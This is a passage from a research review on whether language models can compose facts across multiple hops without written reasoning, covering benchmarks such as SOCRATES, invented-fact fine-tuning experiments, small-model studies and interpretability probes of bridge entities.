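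Models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly when they had to recall the facts from memory. They never exceeded 12% on questions with four or more hops, and they scored 2% to 6% at six hops. These figures are far above anything the 2024 models achieved on SOCRATES as a whole.

However, some tests are stricter than others. Detkov and colleagues removed a chain if Wikidata directly linked any two non-adjacent entities in it, or if an entity's name contained the name of a later one. These rules exclude the Toyota Alphard example and many cases like Johansson's country of birth. They don't describe searching for documents that mention both the head entity and the answer, or filtering out answers that a model can guess without the head entity.

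Their own example, which asks in what year the director of *Jaws* was born, could be answered by a shortcut. It passes their check because Wikidata has no direct link between the film and 1946, Steven Spielberg's birth year. But any short biography of Spielberg is likely to mention both, and a search like the one for SOCRATES would almost certainly remove the question. Khandelwal and Pavlick found no trace of the director inside a small Llama 3 model that answered questions of this kind correctly, which makes a direct link from film to year a serious possibility.

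Choosing popular entities raises scores because more documents mention both ends of the chain and because the model probably recalls the individual facts more reliably. Some of the 37% to 64% must therefore come from something other than composition, but there is no sound way to estimate how much. Dividing by the factor of three from the shortcut-prone comparison would give 12% to 21%, but that estimate would have all the comparison's problems and would also assume that models from 2026 take shortcuts as often as those from 2024.

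Correct answers on longer chains are harder to explain by shortcuts, because the head entity and the answer are further apart and fewer documents should mention both. Scores on these chains fall faster than they would if each additional step were equally difficult. A model that makes one connection 64% of the time would make three in a row about 26% of the time (0.64³), yet no model exceeded 12% at four hops. Such a drop would occur if shortcuts helped with two hops but not with four, or if the models ran out of layers.

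Unstable knowledge alone wouldn't explain low scores on longer questions. If a model recalled each fact in a four-fact question 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would still recall all four in 66% of cases.

### Recalling facts and reading them

Detkov and colleagues also put the facts in the prompt. They gave every entity an invented name so that models could not rely on memory, and added 16 other chains with the same relations so that a model had to follow the right one from its beginning. All three models answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions correctly. Kimi's accuracy was 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six, while the other two models fell to chance by six hops.

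Because the names are invented, no association from pretraining can help here. The perfect two-hop scores therefore show that the model can combine facts without writing out the steps, though only facts it has just read. The gap between 100% and 37–64% must come from having to retrieve the facts from the weights, perhaps because retrieval uses layers that the model could otherwise use to combine them.

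With real names and the facts still in the prompt, accuracy at six hops was 36% to 71%, far higher than from the prompt alone (4% to 29%) or from memory alone (2% to 6%). Detkov and colleagues attribute this to the models being able to use both sources. That may be right, since memory can confirm a step that the model is unsure of in the text. But real names could also bring the shortcut back. The prompt contains 17 chains, each with its own possible answer, and a weak association between the head entity and the answer could be enough to choose among 17 candidates even if it is too weak to produce the answer without them.

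How well models combine information given in the prompt also depends heavily on its format. In another part of the benchmark, 15 models with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters saw a list of links among 50 to 60 randomly labelled points. Strong models could name a direct neighbour of a point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. With about three links per point, a random choice would be right roughly one time in seven. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports much higher accuracy with look-up tables in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 followed two and three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75% of the time, provided the prompt repeated the problem and the tables.

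### Closed models in 2025 and 2026

That post, from January 2026, also has the most informative results for closed models. Its questions are like the one about Tesla's age at death and the element radon, and the model must answer immediately. Some prompts end with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, which adds nothing to the question but gives the model more positions at which to compute.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
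|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, without filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

At four hops, every model scored at or near chance. Newer models didn't always do better, since Claude Opus 4 outscored the later Opus 4.5.

These scores cover all questions, including those that rely on facts the model doesn't know. Excluding those questions should make little difference for strong models, because Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly. It also answered 96.8% of the multi-hop questions correctly when it could reason in writing, so few questions are faulty.

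Answers given after filler still meet the definition of latent, because the model writes no intermediate result and the filler is the same for every question. The filler numbers let the model do more work in parallel, but they don't lengthen the sequence of steps, because a later position can use an earlier position's result only in the layers after the one that produced it. Gemini's 46% without filler was obtained under conditions closer to those in SOCRATES.

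The controls here are stricter than those of Detkov and colleagues in one respect, because the 5% limit on guessing means guesses can explain only a small part of Gemini's score. This test also lacks a document search, but the three-hop questions provide some reassurance that Gemini isn't relying on shortcuts. For example, Gemini correctly answered a question about the day of the month on which a winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature was born, where the year of the prize is 1900 plus the atomic number of lanthanum. Lanthanum's atomic number is 57, the 1957 laureate is Albert Camus, and he was born on the 7th. It is hard to imagine a text from which a model could have learned to associate lanthanum with the day of Camus's birth.

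The larger doubt about Gemini is whether it used hidden reasoning. The author estimates a little under a 10% chance that this significantly inflated the scores. Limiting the output to 20 tokens, which would leave hardly any room for hidden reasoning, made little difference to the scores. If Gemini had been writing out hidden steps, it should also have done well on four-hop questions, but it did not.

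These questions are also relevant to the poor results on year questions. Most have a number as the bridge entity, and many use it to find the winner of an award in a particular year. GPT-4 scored 9.7% on them, and Gemini scored 46% to 60%. GPT-4's score is close to GPT-4o's 5.7% on the year questions in SOCRATES. The two tests use different questions and scoring, so these scores don't establish a trend. But they suggest that the failure with years in 2024 was a limit of those models rather than an inherent problem with composing facts through a number.

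### Finding two facts and using one to find the other

A related experiment in the same post separates recalling several facts from chaining them. In 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. One of his test questions was to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. A model can recall 92 and 76 at the same time and add them, since neither fact is needed to find the other. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered "168" in all 128 attempts.

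Shortcuts are very unlikely on such questions, because no one has a reason to write about the sum. On a larger set of these questions, Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%.

Results change when the model has to use the sum to find something else. Gao's harder question is which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is 82, so the answer is lead. Gemini answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without it, while Opus 4.5 failed all 128 attempts. On the larger set of harder questions, Opus 4.5 scored 7.3% and Gemini 36.0%.

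By late 2025, strong models could recall two unrelated facts and combine them without writing out the steps. They were weaker at using the result to look up a further fact, which is the step that a shortcut lets a model skip.

### Broader measures without written reasoning

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff report results for 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), working without a chain of thought on 43 benchmarks that cover many kinds of task. They estimate how long each task takes a person and find the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. This length was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and had doubled roughly every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days).

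This measures overall ability, without shortcut controls like those in SOCRATES. The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding and knowledge, among other things. Ward and his co-authors acknowledge that some questions test factual recall, so the figure tracks reasoning imperfectly. A model can remember an answer that a person would need three minutes to look up.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on the same tasks for the newer GPT-6 Astra and estimates its time horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is rough because Astra gets so many of the tasks right that they no longer measure it well. The earlier study's median forecast was about 7 minutes by 2028. Astra improved most clearly on tasks that need sequential steps, including multi-hop look-ups. Opus 4.5 lacked this ability on the question about lead, so scores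 from early 2026 may understate what the strongest models can now do. A gain on look-up tasks doesn't establish how often Astra can chain facts from its own memory when no shortcut is available. Measuring that would take a test with the controls of SOCRATES and more questions whose intermediate answer isn't a year.

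## What do tests on invented facts show?

A test on natural facts can make a shortcut unlikely but can't rule it out, because outsiders rarely know everything a model has read. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the facts. Suppose a program has just paired some names at random, so that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. No older text can connect Russ with Showing. The researcher teaches the model the two facts in separate documents and asks where Russ's spouse was born. If the model does better than chance on many such questions, it can't have learned the answers in pretraining.

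Russ and Hay come from a study that Balesni and colleagues released in 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse* and retitled when they revised it in 2025. The new title is less categorical, which fits the results better, because their models failed when both facts were invented but often succeeded when only one was.

### Two invented facts

The experiment used 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birth city. For 450 of them, the training data included both single-hop facts and the two-hop question, answered once with a chain of thought and once directly. These chains were there to teach the skill. For the other 243, the training data had only the single-hop facts, and the two-hop questions served as the test. With 30 wordings of everything, that makes

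450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 question–answer pairs

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this data. The models learned the single-hop facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the intermediate steps. Without them, all four scored at chance on the test chains.

Accuracy alone could miss some progress, since a model might give the right city more probability without ranking it first. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues compared the training penalty, −log p, for the right city with the penalty for a city picked at random from the other answers. The two penalties stayed nearly identical throughout training, so neither model gave the right city a measurably higher probability than a random one.

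One possible cause is that the model stores the first fact in a later layer than the second, so it can't use them in order. If that were the only problem and facts were stored in layers at random, the model should still answer about half the questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues also forced the order by training the first facts into layers 0–12 of Llama and the second facts into layers 12–24, but the model still failed. This training also made it worse at recalling single facts, which weakens the test a little. They also tried adding a penalty that pushed the model's internal state towards the bridge entity. The model learned to produce the bridge for the training questions but not for new ones, so they couldn't test whether having the bridge would have been enough.

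Llama did score above zero when both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues count this as latent reasoning, but their own explanation casts doubt on that. In a shared document, Russ's name directly helps to predict "Showing", which is how a subject–object shortcut forms. Llama also scored above zero when the prompt contained the facts along with ten other chains. That result doesn't have the same problem, but the model didn't have to recall the facts from training.

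### One invented fact and one natural fact

In the second kind of test, Balesni and colleagues invented only the first fact. They made 17 datasets of about 20 invented facts each. One fact, for example, was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. Llama 3 8B could already name Scala's creator. They fine-tuned the model on the invented facts alone, then asked it for the creator or release year of Nadia's favourite language.

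| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Invented first fact | over 99% |
| Natural second fact | about 65% |
| Both, without written steps | about 20% |

If all the successes came from questions whose second fact Llama had learned, its latent composability was roughly 20/65, or 31%. This is only an estimate, because 20 and 65 are averages over 63 question types.

Balesni and colleagues are nearly right to say that no shortcut could produce this result, but the model might have guessed some answers in two ways. One dataset gives Nadia's country of birth as Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so the model might guess the country from her name. Some questions, such as those about a programming language's paradigm, also have few possible answers, which makes guessing easier. However, Nadia's name gives no hint of Scala. A model that only guessed popular answers would also do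 equally well with the answers shuffled among the questions, but Llama's penalty was much lower for the right answers than for random ones. Guesses may have raised the 20% somewhat, but they don't account for it.

Llama combined facts in this experiment without seeing any two-hop examples, which is odd because the models in the first experiment saw 450 worked chains and learned nothing they could transfer. Balesni and colleagues checked that the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the paraphrases don't explain the difference. They leave the cause open, but experiments on small models suggest one.

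### What small models learn from composed examples

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an 8-layer model from scratch on an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 single-hop facts. They used 38,000 of the facts to build composed examples, which give the head entity, the two relations and the answer but never the bridge entity. The other 2,000 facts appeared only on their own. Their main run used 273,600 composed examples, or 7.2 for each of the 38,000 facts.

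After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned over 99% of its training data. Up to that point, it had answered at most 9.2% of new combinations of the 38,000 facts correctly. After around 50 times as many steps, that figure rose to nearly 100%. Researchers use the term "grokking" for improvement that comes long after a model has memorized its training data. Even after two million steps, the model had not learned to combine the 2,000 facts it had seen only on their own.

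Wang and colleagues explain the late change by how much the model has to store. To memorize everything, it must store the 38,000 facts and the 273,600 composed answers, or 311,600 items. If it composes instead, it looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, so it needs at most two copies of each fact, or 76,000 items. Memorizing is faster to learn, but training penalizes large weights, which gradually pushes the model toward the solution that stores less. The change came earlier with a stronger penalty or more composed examples, which supports this account. With 18 composed examples for each fact, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished memorizing.

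The same account explains why the model failed on the 2,000 facts. The upper layers keep a copy of a fact only if that fact has served as the second step in some training example, because nothing in training rewards the model for copying other facts there.

When the model instead had to say which of two entities had the higher value for an attribute such as age, it also succeeded with facts it had seen only on their own. It can look up both values at the same time in its lower layers, so it doesn't need second copies of the facts. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar pattern on natural facts. It could add two recalled numbers but mostly failed to use the sum to look up something else.

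### Why the second fact is the obstacle

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the two positions in the chain separately. Their small model eventually learned to use a fact it had seen only in isolation as the first step, but never as the second. When they then removed selected facts from the second position in all the composed training examples and left everything else in place, the model failed on new questions that needed those facts second, even though its training included examples that used them first.

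*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) found that a fact became usable in either position of a two-hop question only after appearing in that position in training. By contrast, Ye and colleagues saw the first step transfer, though only late in training. The results may differ because of the length of training or the data used.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for why the second step fails. When the model learns a single fact, its lower layers retrieve the answer and its upper layers only convert it into output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive the bridge entity and must look up a fact about it, which they were not trained to do for that fact.

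They tested this with a looped model, which passes the input through one set of layers twice, so the layers that learned the single facts also handle the second step. The table gives accuracy for the looped GPT-style model, first on artificial symbols and then on sentences made from Wikidata facts. "Practised" means that composed training examples used facts of that kind in both positions.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model, symbols | Looped, symbols | Looped, sentences |
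|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | succeeds | 100% | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Practised | improves late | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Seen only alone | near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | near chance | 84% | 66% |

The looped model was trained on no extra composed examples, so the facts were stored well enough. The standard model couldn't retrieve them at the point in its computation where it had to use them.

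This would explain the contrast in Balesni and colleagues' results. In their 243 test chains, the model had seen each fact only on its own, as in the bottom row. In the Scala test, only the first fact was new. Pretraining text may well have used facts about Scala as a second step, for example in sentences that mention "the language's creator" without naming the language again. That test would then resemble the second row, where small models succeed. The match is only suggestive, because nobody outside Meta can check how Llama's pretraining text used those facts.

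### People who never appear in a composed sentence

The small models above mostly learned from strings of symbols. Karmim, Martí and colleagues used short English biographies of 100,000 invented people in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. Each person has six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. A typical two-hop question asks for the birthday of someone's friend.

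They divided the people into an exposed group and a held-out group, with no friendships or enmities between the two. Everyone had a biography in the pretraining text, but only the exposed people also appeared in composed text. Some of the composed text was in RDF, a format in which each fact has a subject, a relation and an object. After pretraining a small GPT-2 model, they fine-tuned it on questions about 75% of the exposed people and tested it on the other 25% and the held-out group.

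| Composed text in pretraining | Exposed, single-hop | Exposed, two-hop | Held-out, single-hop | Held-out, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (RDF for single facts only) | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| English, bridge unnamed | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| English, bridge named | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| RDF, bridge unnamed | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| English and RDF, bridge both named and unnamed | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.01 |

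Two-hop accuracy reached 76% for the exposed people and never exceeded 2% for the others. Poor recall can't explain the failure. In the last row, a model that recalled each held-out fact 82% of the time and always combined what it recalled would score about 67% (0.82²). A Llama-style model trained on RDF text that left the bridge unnamed recalled 99% of the single facts about held-out people but answered only 1% of the two-hop questions about them.

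The 0.76 needs more caution because the exposed people in the test had not appeared in fine-tuning but had appeared in the composed pretraining text. That text may already have stated the answer to a test question, such as the birthday of a person's friend, in which case the model could have remembered it as a single fact. Karmim and colleagues suspect that exposure creates associations tied to particular entities, rather than a procedure that the model could apply to others.

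The results for text that names the bridge fit this reading. If a sentence names the friend before giving the birthday, the model can predict the date from the friend's name, as it would in the friend's own biography. If the sentence leaves the name out, the model has to link the date to the person at the start of the sentence. Only the second kind of text raised two-hop scores when used alone, as one would expect if models were learning direct links.

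Three-hop accuracy was about 0.01 for everyone, including the exposed people. This is also consistent with memorized associations, but it doesn't prove that the model couldn't compose two hops. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found that as the number of hops increases, the training data a small model needs grows exponentially and the number of layers it needs grows linearly. A model could therefore learn to combine two facts and still fail with three.

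Karmim and colleagues conclude that latent multi-hop reasoning requires exposure to composed text in pretraining. Their experiment can't show whether the person or the friend needs that exposure. Friendships stay within each group, so a held-out person's friend is also held out, and the model has never used the friend's birthday as a second step. The results of Ye and colleagues suggest that the friend needs the exposure. Another result counts against the broadest version of the claim, that every entity must appear in composed text. Llama could combine the invented fact about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen with a natural fact about Scala, although she never appeared in a composed sentence.

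### A direct link that no document contains

Inventing the facts rules out a link from pretraining, but the model can still form a direct link while it learns the two facts separately. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) found a case of this in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*.

Lin and colleagues trained small models on facts of the form a → b and b → c, with no examples combining the two. As expected, the models couldn't get from a to c. The researchers then added examples of the form b → b, in which the model only has to repeat the bridge entity. In the simplest version of the task, this "identity bridge" raised accuracy on the unseen two-hop questions to almost 100%. When they kept the added examples for only some of the bridge entities, accuracy closely followed the proportion they kept.

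That looks like composition, but a one-layer model that can't perform two steps also succeeded. It gives every possible answer a score by adding one number for each symbol in the question:

score(c) = W[a, c] + W[r1, c] + W[r2, c]

W is a table of learned numbers, with a row for each input symbol and a column for each possible answer. The model has no step in which it could find b and then use it. It gets the answer right because training made a's row favour c, although a and c never appeared together in the training data.

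This happens because training tends to produce simple solutions, in which rows share the same structure. The examples b → b and b → c give b's row high values for both b and c. The fact a → b requires a high value for b in a's row. The simplest solution is to make a's row resemble b's, which also gives a's row a high value for c. Lin and colleagues prove that this works in the simplest version of the task and that the model fails without the b → b examples.

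Such a link works less well when a has several first relations, each leading to a different answer, because a's row favours all of those answers and the sum can't match each one to its own relation. As expected, accuracy fell as the number of relations increased, in the one-layer model, standard GPT-2, and models in the style of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. Stronger weight penalties or smaller starting weights helped GPT-2 in the harder versions. They also brought its internal state after reading a and r1 closer to its state for b, which looks more like composition.

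The document search behind SOCRATES can't detect links of this kind. The test still offers some protection against them, because people and places have many relations, and a direct link that ignores the relation would often give the wrong answer.

Lin and colleagues looked for the effect in full-sized models that they fine-tuned on natural single-hop facts. They then tested prompts that left out the first relation, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". The author's birthplace became much more probable for questions the models had newly learned to answer, but only slightly more probable for those they still got wrong. This may reflect a direct link between novel and city. But the models could also be interpreting the prompt as referring to the author, as a human reader would, and still be combining the two facts.

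### Facts in the prompt

The birth-year test in *Physics of Language Models* also uses invented facts, assigning random years to random names. The prompt states these facts, so the models don't have to recall anything. Every model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within 5 points of chance. The same models scored at least 99% on a single-hop version with no background text, so they could find a stated year but mostly couldn't follow one link to it.

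The models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and no training beyond pretraining. The result doesn't extend to stronger models, since those in *ImplicitHop* answered every two-hop question from facts in the prompt. But it suggests that models learn even this simple skill slowly from ordinary web text. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, who ran the experiments, recommends adding easy multi-hop examples early in pretraining.

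### Do the results apply to natural facts?

Balesni and colleagues argue that fine-tuned facts are fairly similar to pretrained ones. Their models could use the invented facts in written reasoning, so they had learned more than a set of sentences. Pretrained and fine-tuned models also share an unusual weakness, the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B.

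But facts that a model recalls equally well can differ in how it can use them. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support further inferences, from "inert" ones, which a model can recall but not use for the task at hand. A measure of how the model represented a relation before fine-tuning was a better predictor of further inferences than recall was. These inferences were statistical, such as guessing someone's native language from where they grew up, so the result is only indirect evidence about two-hop questions.

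The training text may also matter. Each of Balesni and colleagues' 30 wordings asks for the fact and states it outright. In experiments on the invented country of Andoria, a model of the same size combined two invented facts far more often after training on text that required the reader to infer them. The Andoria experiments used different questions and scoring, so their results aren't directly comparable with the chance-level results for Russ and Hay. Even so, they are good evidence that a model can sometimes combine two facts learned in fine-tuning.

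Balesni and colleagues' training data also did little to encourage composition. Each of the 450 worked chains had one composed fact and two single-hop facts, a ratio of 0.5, compared with 7.2 in Wang and colleagues' main run. Balesni and colleagues don't know whether ordinary pretraining text has a ratio closer to 7.2, but they consider Wang and colleagues' very long training of small models markedly different from how companies train large ones.

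Successes on natural facts don't contradict the small-model results. OLMo combined some pairs of facts that never shared a training sequence, and the models in *ImplicitHop* did much better, though with weaker controls. All of these models could have had the necessary practice. For example, "The author of *The Stranger* was born on 7 November 1913" gives Albert Camus's birthday after a description of him instead of his name. A model that has read enough sentences like this may be able to recall his birthday as a second step after other descriptions of him, including one it has never seen, such as one that identifies him by the year of his Nobel Prize.

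If that is how models learn to compose, they should do better when pretraining text often states the second fact after a description of its subject. The gap between country and year questions in SOCRATES is consistent with this, since ordinary text probably gives models more practice with countries, but countries and years also differ in other ways. OLMo's training data is public, so researchers could test the prediction more directly by counting how often each fact follows a description of its subject, then checking whether the model does better on two-hop questions that end in the more frequent facts.

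## Can a model's internal activity show which route it took?

If a model answers the Olympics question by composing facts, it has to represent 1984 internally, and later layers have to use that representation to find the host country. A direct link from Scarlett Johansson's name to the United States needs neither step. Researchers therefore look for the bridge entity (here, 1984) inside a model while it processes a question. This tests for composition more directly than comparing knowledge neurons, which shows only how many units single-hop and multi-hop questions share.

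At each layer, a model computes a hidden state for every token of the prompt. This is a long list of numbers that encodes what the model has computed at that position so far, and the next layer takes it as input. Layers can also copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the most important positions are "Imagine" and "is". The model could first identify John Lennon at "Imagine", because that token completes the description of the bridge entity. It has to produce the answer at "is", the last token.

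Three claims about a model's internal activity are easy to confuse. The first is that a researcher can decode the bridge entity, "John Lennon", from that activity. The second is that the bridge entity affects the answer, so that replacing Lennon with another singer in that activity would make the model name a different spouse. The third and strongest is that the song affects the answer only through Lennon, and only this claim rules out a direct link between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono.

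### Testing the two hops separately

In their study of February 2024, which came before SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues tested each hop separately in three Llama 2 models, using 45,595 prompts of 52 types. To measure how strongly a model recalls the bridge entity, they took the hidden state at the end of its description and converted it into next-token probabilities, which the model normally does only after its last layer:

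recall = log p(first token of "Stevie Wonder" | hidden state after "the singer of 'Superstition'")

This number means little by itself, so they compared it between prompts. If the model identifies the singer, it should recall Stevie Wonder more strongly when the prompt mentions "Superstition" than when it mentions "Thriller". But the same would happen if the model associated the title with Wonder regardless of what the prompt asked. So they also kept the song and changed the relation, replacing "the singer of 'Superstition'" with "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'".

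For the second hop, they tested whether stronger recall of the bridge entity brings the model's answer closer to the one it gives when the prompt names him. Let p₁ be the model's next-token probabilities after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", and p₂ those after "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The score is

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂), where H(q, p) = −Σ p log q

A higher score means that the two sets of probabilities are more alike. They then changed the hidden state x slightly in the direction that raises recall fastest,

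x + α · ∇recall(x)

and checked whether consistency rises as α increases from zero.

The table gives the percentage of prompts with the expected result at each model's best layer. Chance is 50%.

| Llama 2 model | First hop, song changed | First hop, relation changed | Second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| 13B | 72% | 64% | 65% |
| 70B | 78% | 76% | 61% |

The evidence for the first hop is fairly strong and grows with model size. The evidence for the second hop is weaker. Yang and colleagues call it moderate, and it doesn't grow with model size.

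These percentages count how often an effect goes in the expected direction, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. The test of the second hop also measures what extra recall would do, not whether the recall already present produced the answer. An effect can count even when the model answers incorrectly, because the score compares the model's two sets of probabilities with each other.

In the 7B model, both hops gave the expected result for 46% of prompts when the song changed and 38% when the relation changed. These rates are above the 25% expected if each hop were a coin toss, but close to the roughly 45% (0.71 × 0.64) and 40% expected if the hops succeeded independently at their best rates. The comparison is rough because the best rates come from different layers, but there is little sign that the prompts on which the model recalls the bridge entity are also the ones on which recalling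 it helps.

Some types of question did much better than average. With the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types passed a stricter threshold for both hops together (64%, or 0.8²) when the head entity changed. One type passed in all three models and with both kinds of change. It asks for the national anthem of a country described indirectly, such as the one led by President Lazarus Chakwera (Malawi, the bridge entity). Text about Chakwera may well mention Malawi's anthem too, and this study didn't search documents to exclude such pairs. A question can therefore give strong evidence of a bridge entity and still allow a shortcut.

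### Decoding the bridge entity

Biran and colleagues used a decoding method called Patchscopes. They gave the model a prompt with short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by "x". They then replaced the hidden state at "x" with one taken from the two-hop question and let the model continue the text. If it described John Lennon, they concluded that the hidden state from the question encoded him.

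Patchscopes can find entities in early layers, before they show up as likely next tokens, but it is a lenient test. Biran and colleagues inserted the state from every layer into every layer of the new prompt and generated three continuations each time. For a model with 32 layers, that makes about 3,000 attempts per position, and one match was enough to count the entity as found. The layers after the insertion may also help identify the entity. They could turn a state that encodes only "the performer of Imagine" into "John Lennon".

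They compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong although it could recall both facts. They had already removed from both groups the questions that the model could answer without the head entity or without the first relation. The table shows how often they decoded the bridge entity at the end of its description, and the average layer at which it first appeared.

| Model (layers) | Decoded, right answers | Decoded, wrong answers | First layer, right answers | First layer, wrong answers |
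|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The bridge entity was nearly as easy to decode when the models failed as when they succeeded, so decoding it doesn't show that the models used it. The same is true of the answer entity, which could be decoded at the last token in 33% to 65% of the questions the models got wrong.

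At the last token, the answer usually appeared in the middle or upper layers, after the bridge entity appeared at the end of its description. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues infer that the model resolves the first hop early, passes the result to the last token in the middle layers, and resolves the second hop later. They attribute many failures to the model identifying the bridge entity too late. The table only partly supports this. For wrong answers, the bridge entity appeared later in four of the six models, though by only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and slightly earlier in the other two.

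They also blocked the last token from reading the end of the description, seven layers at a time, to see whether the answer changed. Using this test and two decoding checks, they detected relevant information passing between these two positions in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions. But the description ends with the name of the head entity, "Imagine", so a direct association between the song and Yoko Ono would travel along the same path. Blocking that path disrupts both the shortcut and multi-hop reasoning.

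### Giving the model more layers

Back-patching is a more direct test of the idea that models run out of layers. Biran and colleagues took a hidden state from a later layer and inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, so that the model could process it again with layers it had already used.

For 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. The models had learned both facts, so this suggests many failures depended on where in the network a fact had to be used. This finding is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results with looped models.

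The percentages are upper limits, because the researchers chose the best pair of layers after seeing the results. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs in which the source layer comes after the target layer, and disrupting the model at one of them might produce a common answer by luck. Counting how often the same search produces a particular wrong answer would show how much luck contributes. Luck probably doesn't explain all the successes, since those in Llama 2 13B formed a pattern. When the researchers patched the last token, the successes came mostly from inserting upper-layer states into lower layers, as the proposed explanation predicts.

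However, back-patching doesn't show which route the model took. *Layer-Order Inversion* gives another possible explanation: inserting a later state into an early layer makes it easier for the model to recall the answer directly. Since both explanations predict more correct answers, a researcher would have to track what happens to the bridge entity when back-patching succeeds to choose between them.

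### Countries and years again

Yang and colleagues applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B, a small open model, using only SOCRATES questions for which the model could recall both facts. They could decode the bridge entity from the model's activity at the end of the description more often when it was a country than when it was a year. This matches the scores by bridge type and suggests that part of the difficulty with year questions arises in the first hop.

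The method could explain part of the difference. *Layer-Order Inversion* warns that Patchscopes can generate common entities, such as countries and cities, more or less at random when the inserted state comes from an early layer. If the model tends to produce countries, it is much more likely to name the right bridge entity by chance when that entity is a country than when it is a year. However, in the earlier Llama 2 study, which didn't rely on generated text, the type of question with the most consistent evidence also had a country as its bridge. This makes it less likely that chance matches explain the whole difference.

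Even if the difference is real, it is a correlation across types of question. Countries may be easier both to decode and to combine with other facts because they are common in pretraining text. To show that a clearer representation causes better answers, a researcher would have to strengthen the representation of the year and see whether the model names the right Nobel laureate more often.

### Answers that appear without the bridge, or before it

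Khandelwal and Pavlick, who found no trace of the bridge entity in some tasks, linked its absence to how a model represents the entities. The direct mechanism dominated when one constant shift led from head entities to answers:

vector(answer) ≈ vector(head entity) + v

The vectors are lists of numbers that represent each entity, and v is the same for every pair in the task. If the relation holds, the model can get near the right answer by adding v, without first finding the bridge entity. This isn't quite a shortcut in the narrow sense, because the model may need the whole question to know which v to add. The finding is about which tasks show a visible intermediate step, and a model could still represent a bridge entity in a form the decoder doesn't recognize.

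*Layer-Order Inversion* challenges the idea that models resolve later hops in deeper layers. It applies Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions with two to four hops. It counts only questions where the model got the final answer and every single-hop fact right. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first appeared in Llama 3 8B. The last column gives the share of questions in which the answer appeared first, among those where both entities could be found.

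| Hops | First bridge entity, at the head entity | Answer, at the last token | Answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% of 258 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% of 185 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% of 116 |

The paper's claim that inversion does not occur in two-hop questions is true only on average, because the answer came first in more than a third of the individual cases. There may also be exceptions to the averages in Biran and colleagues' results.

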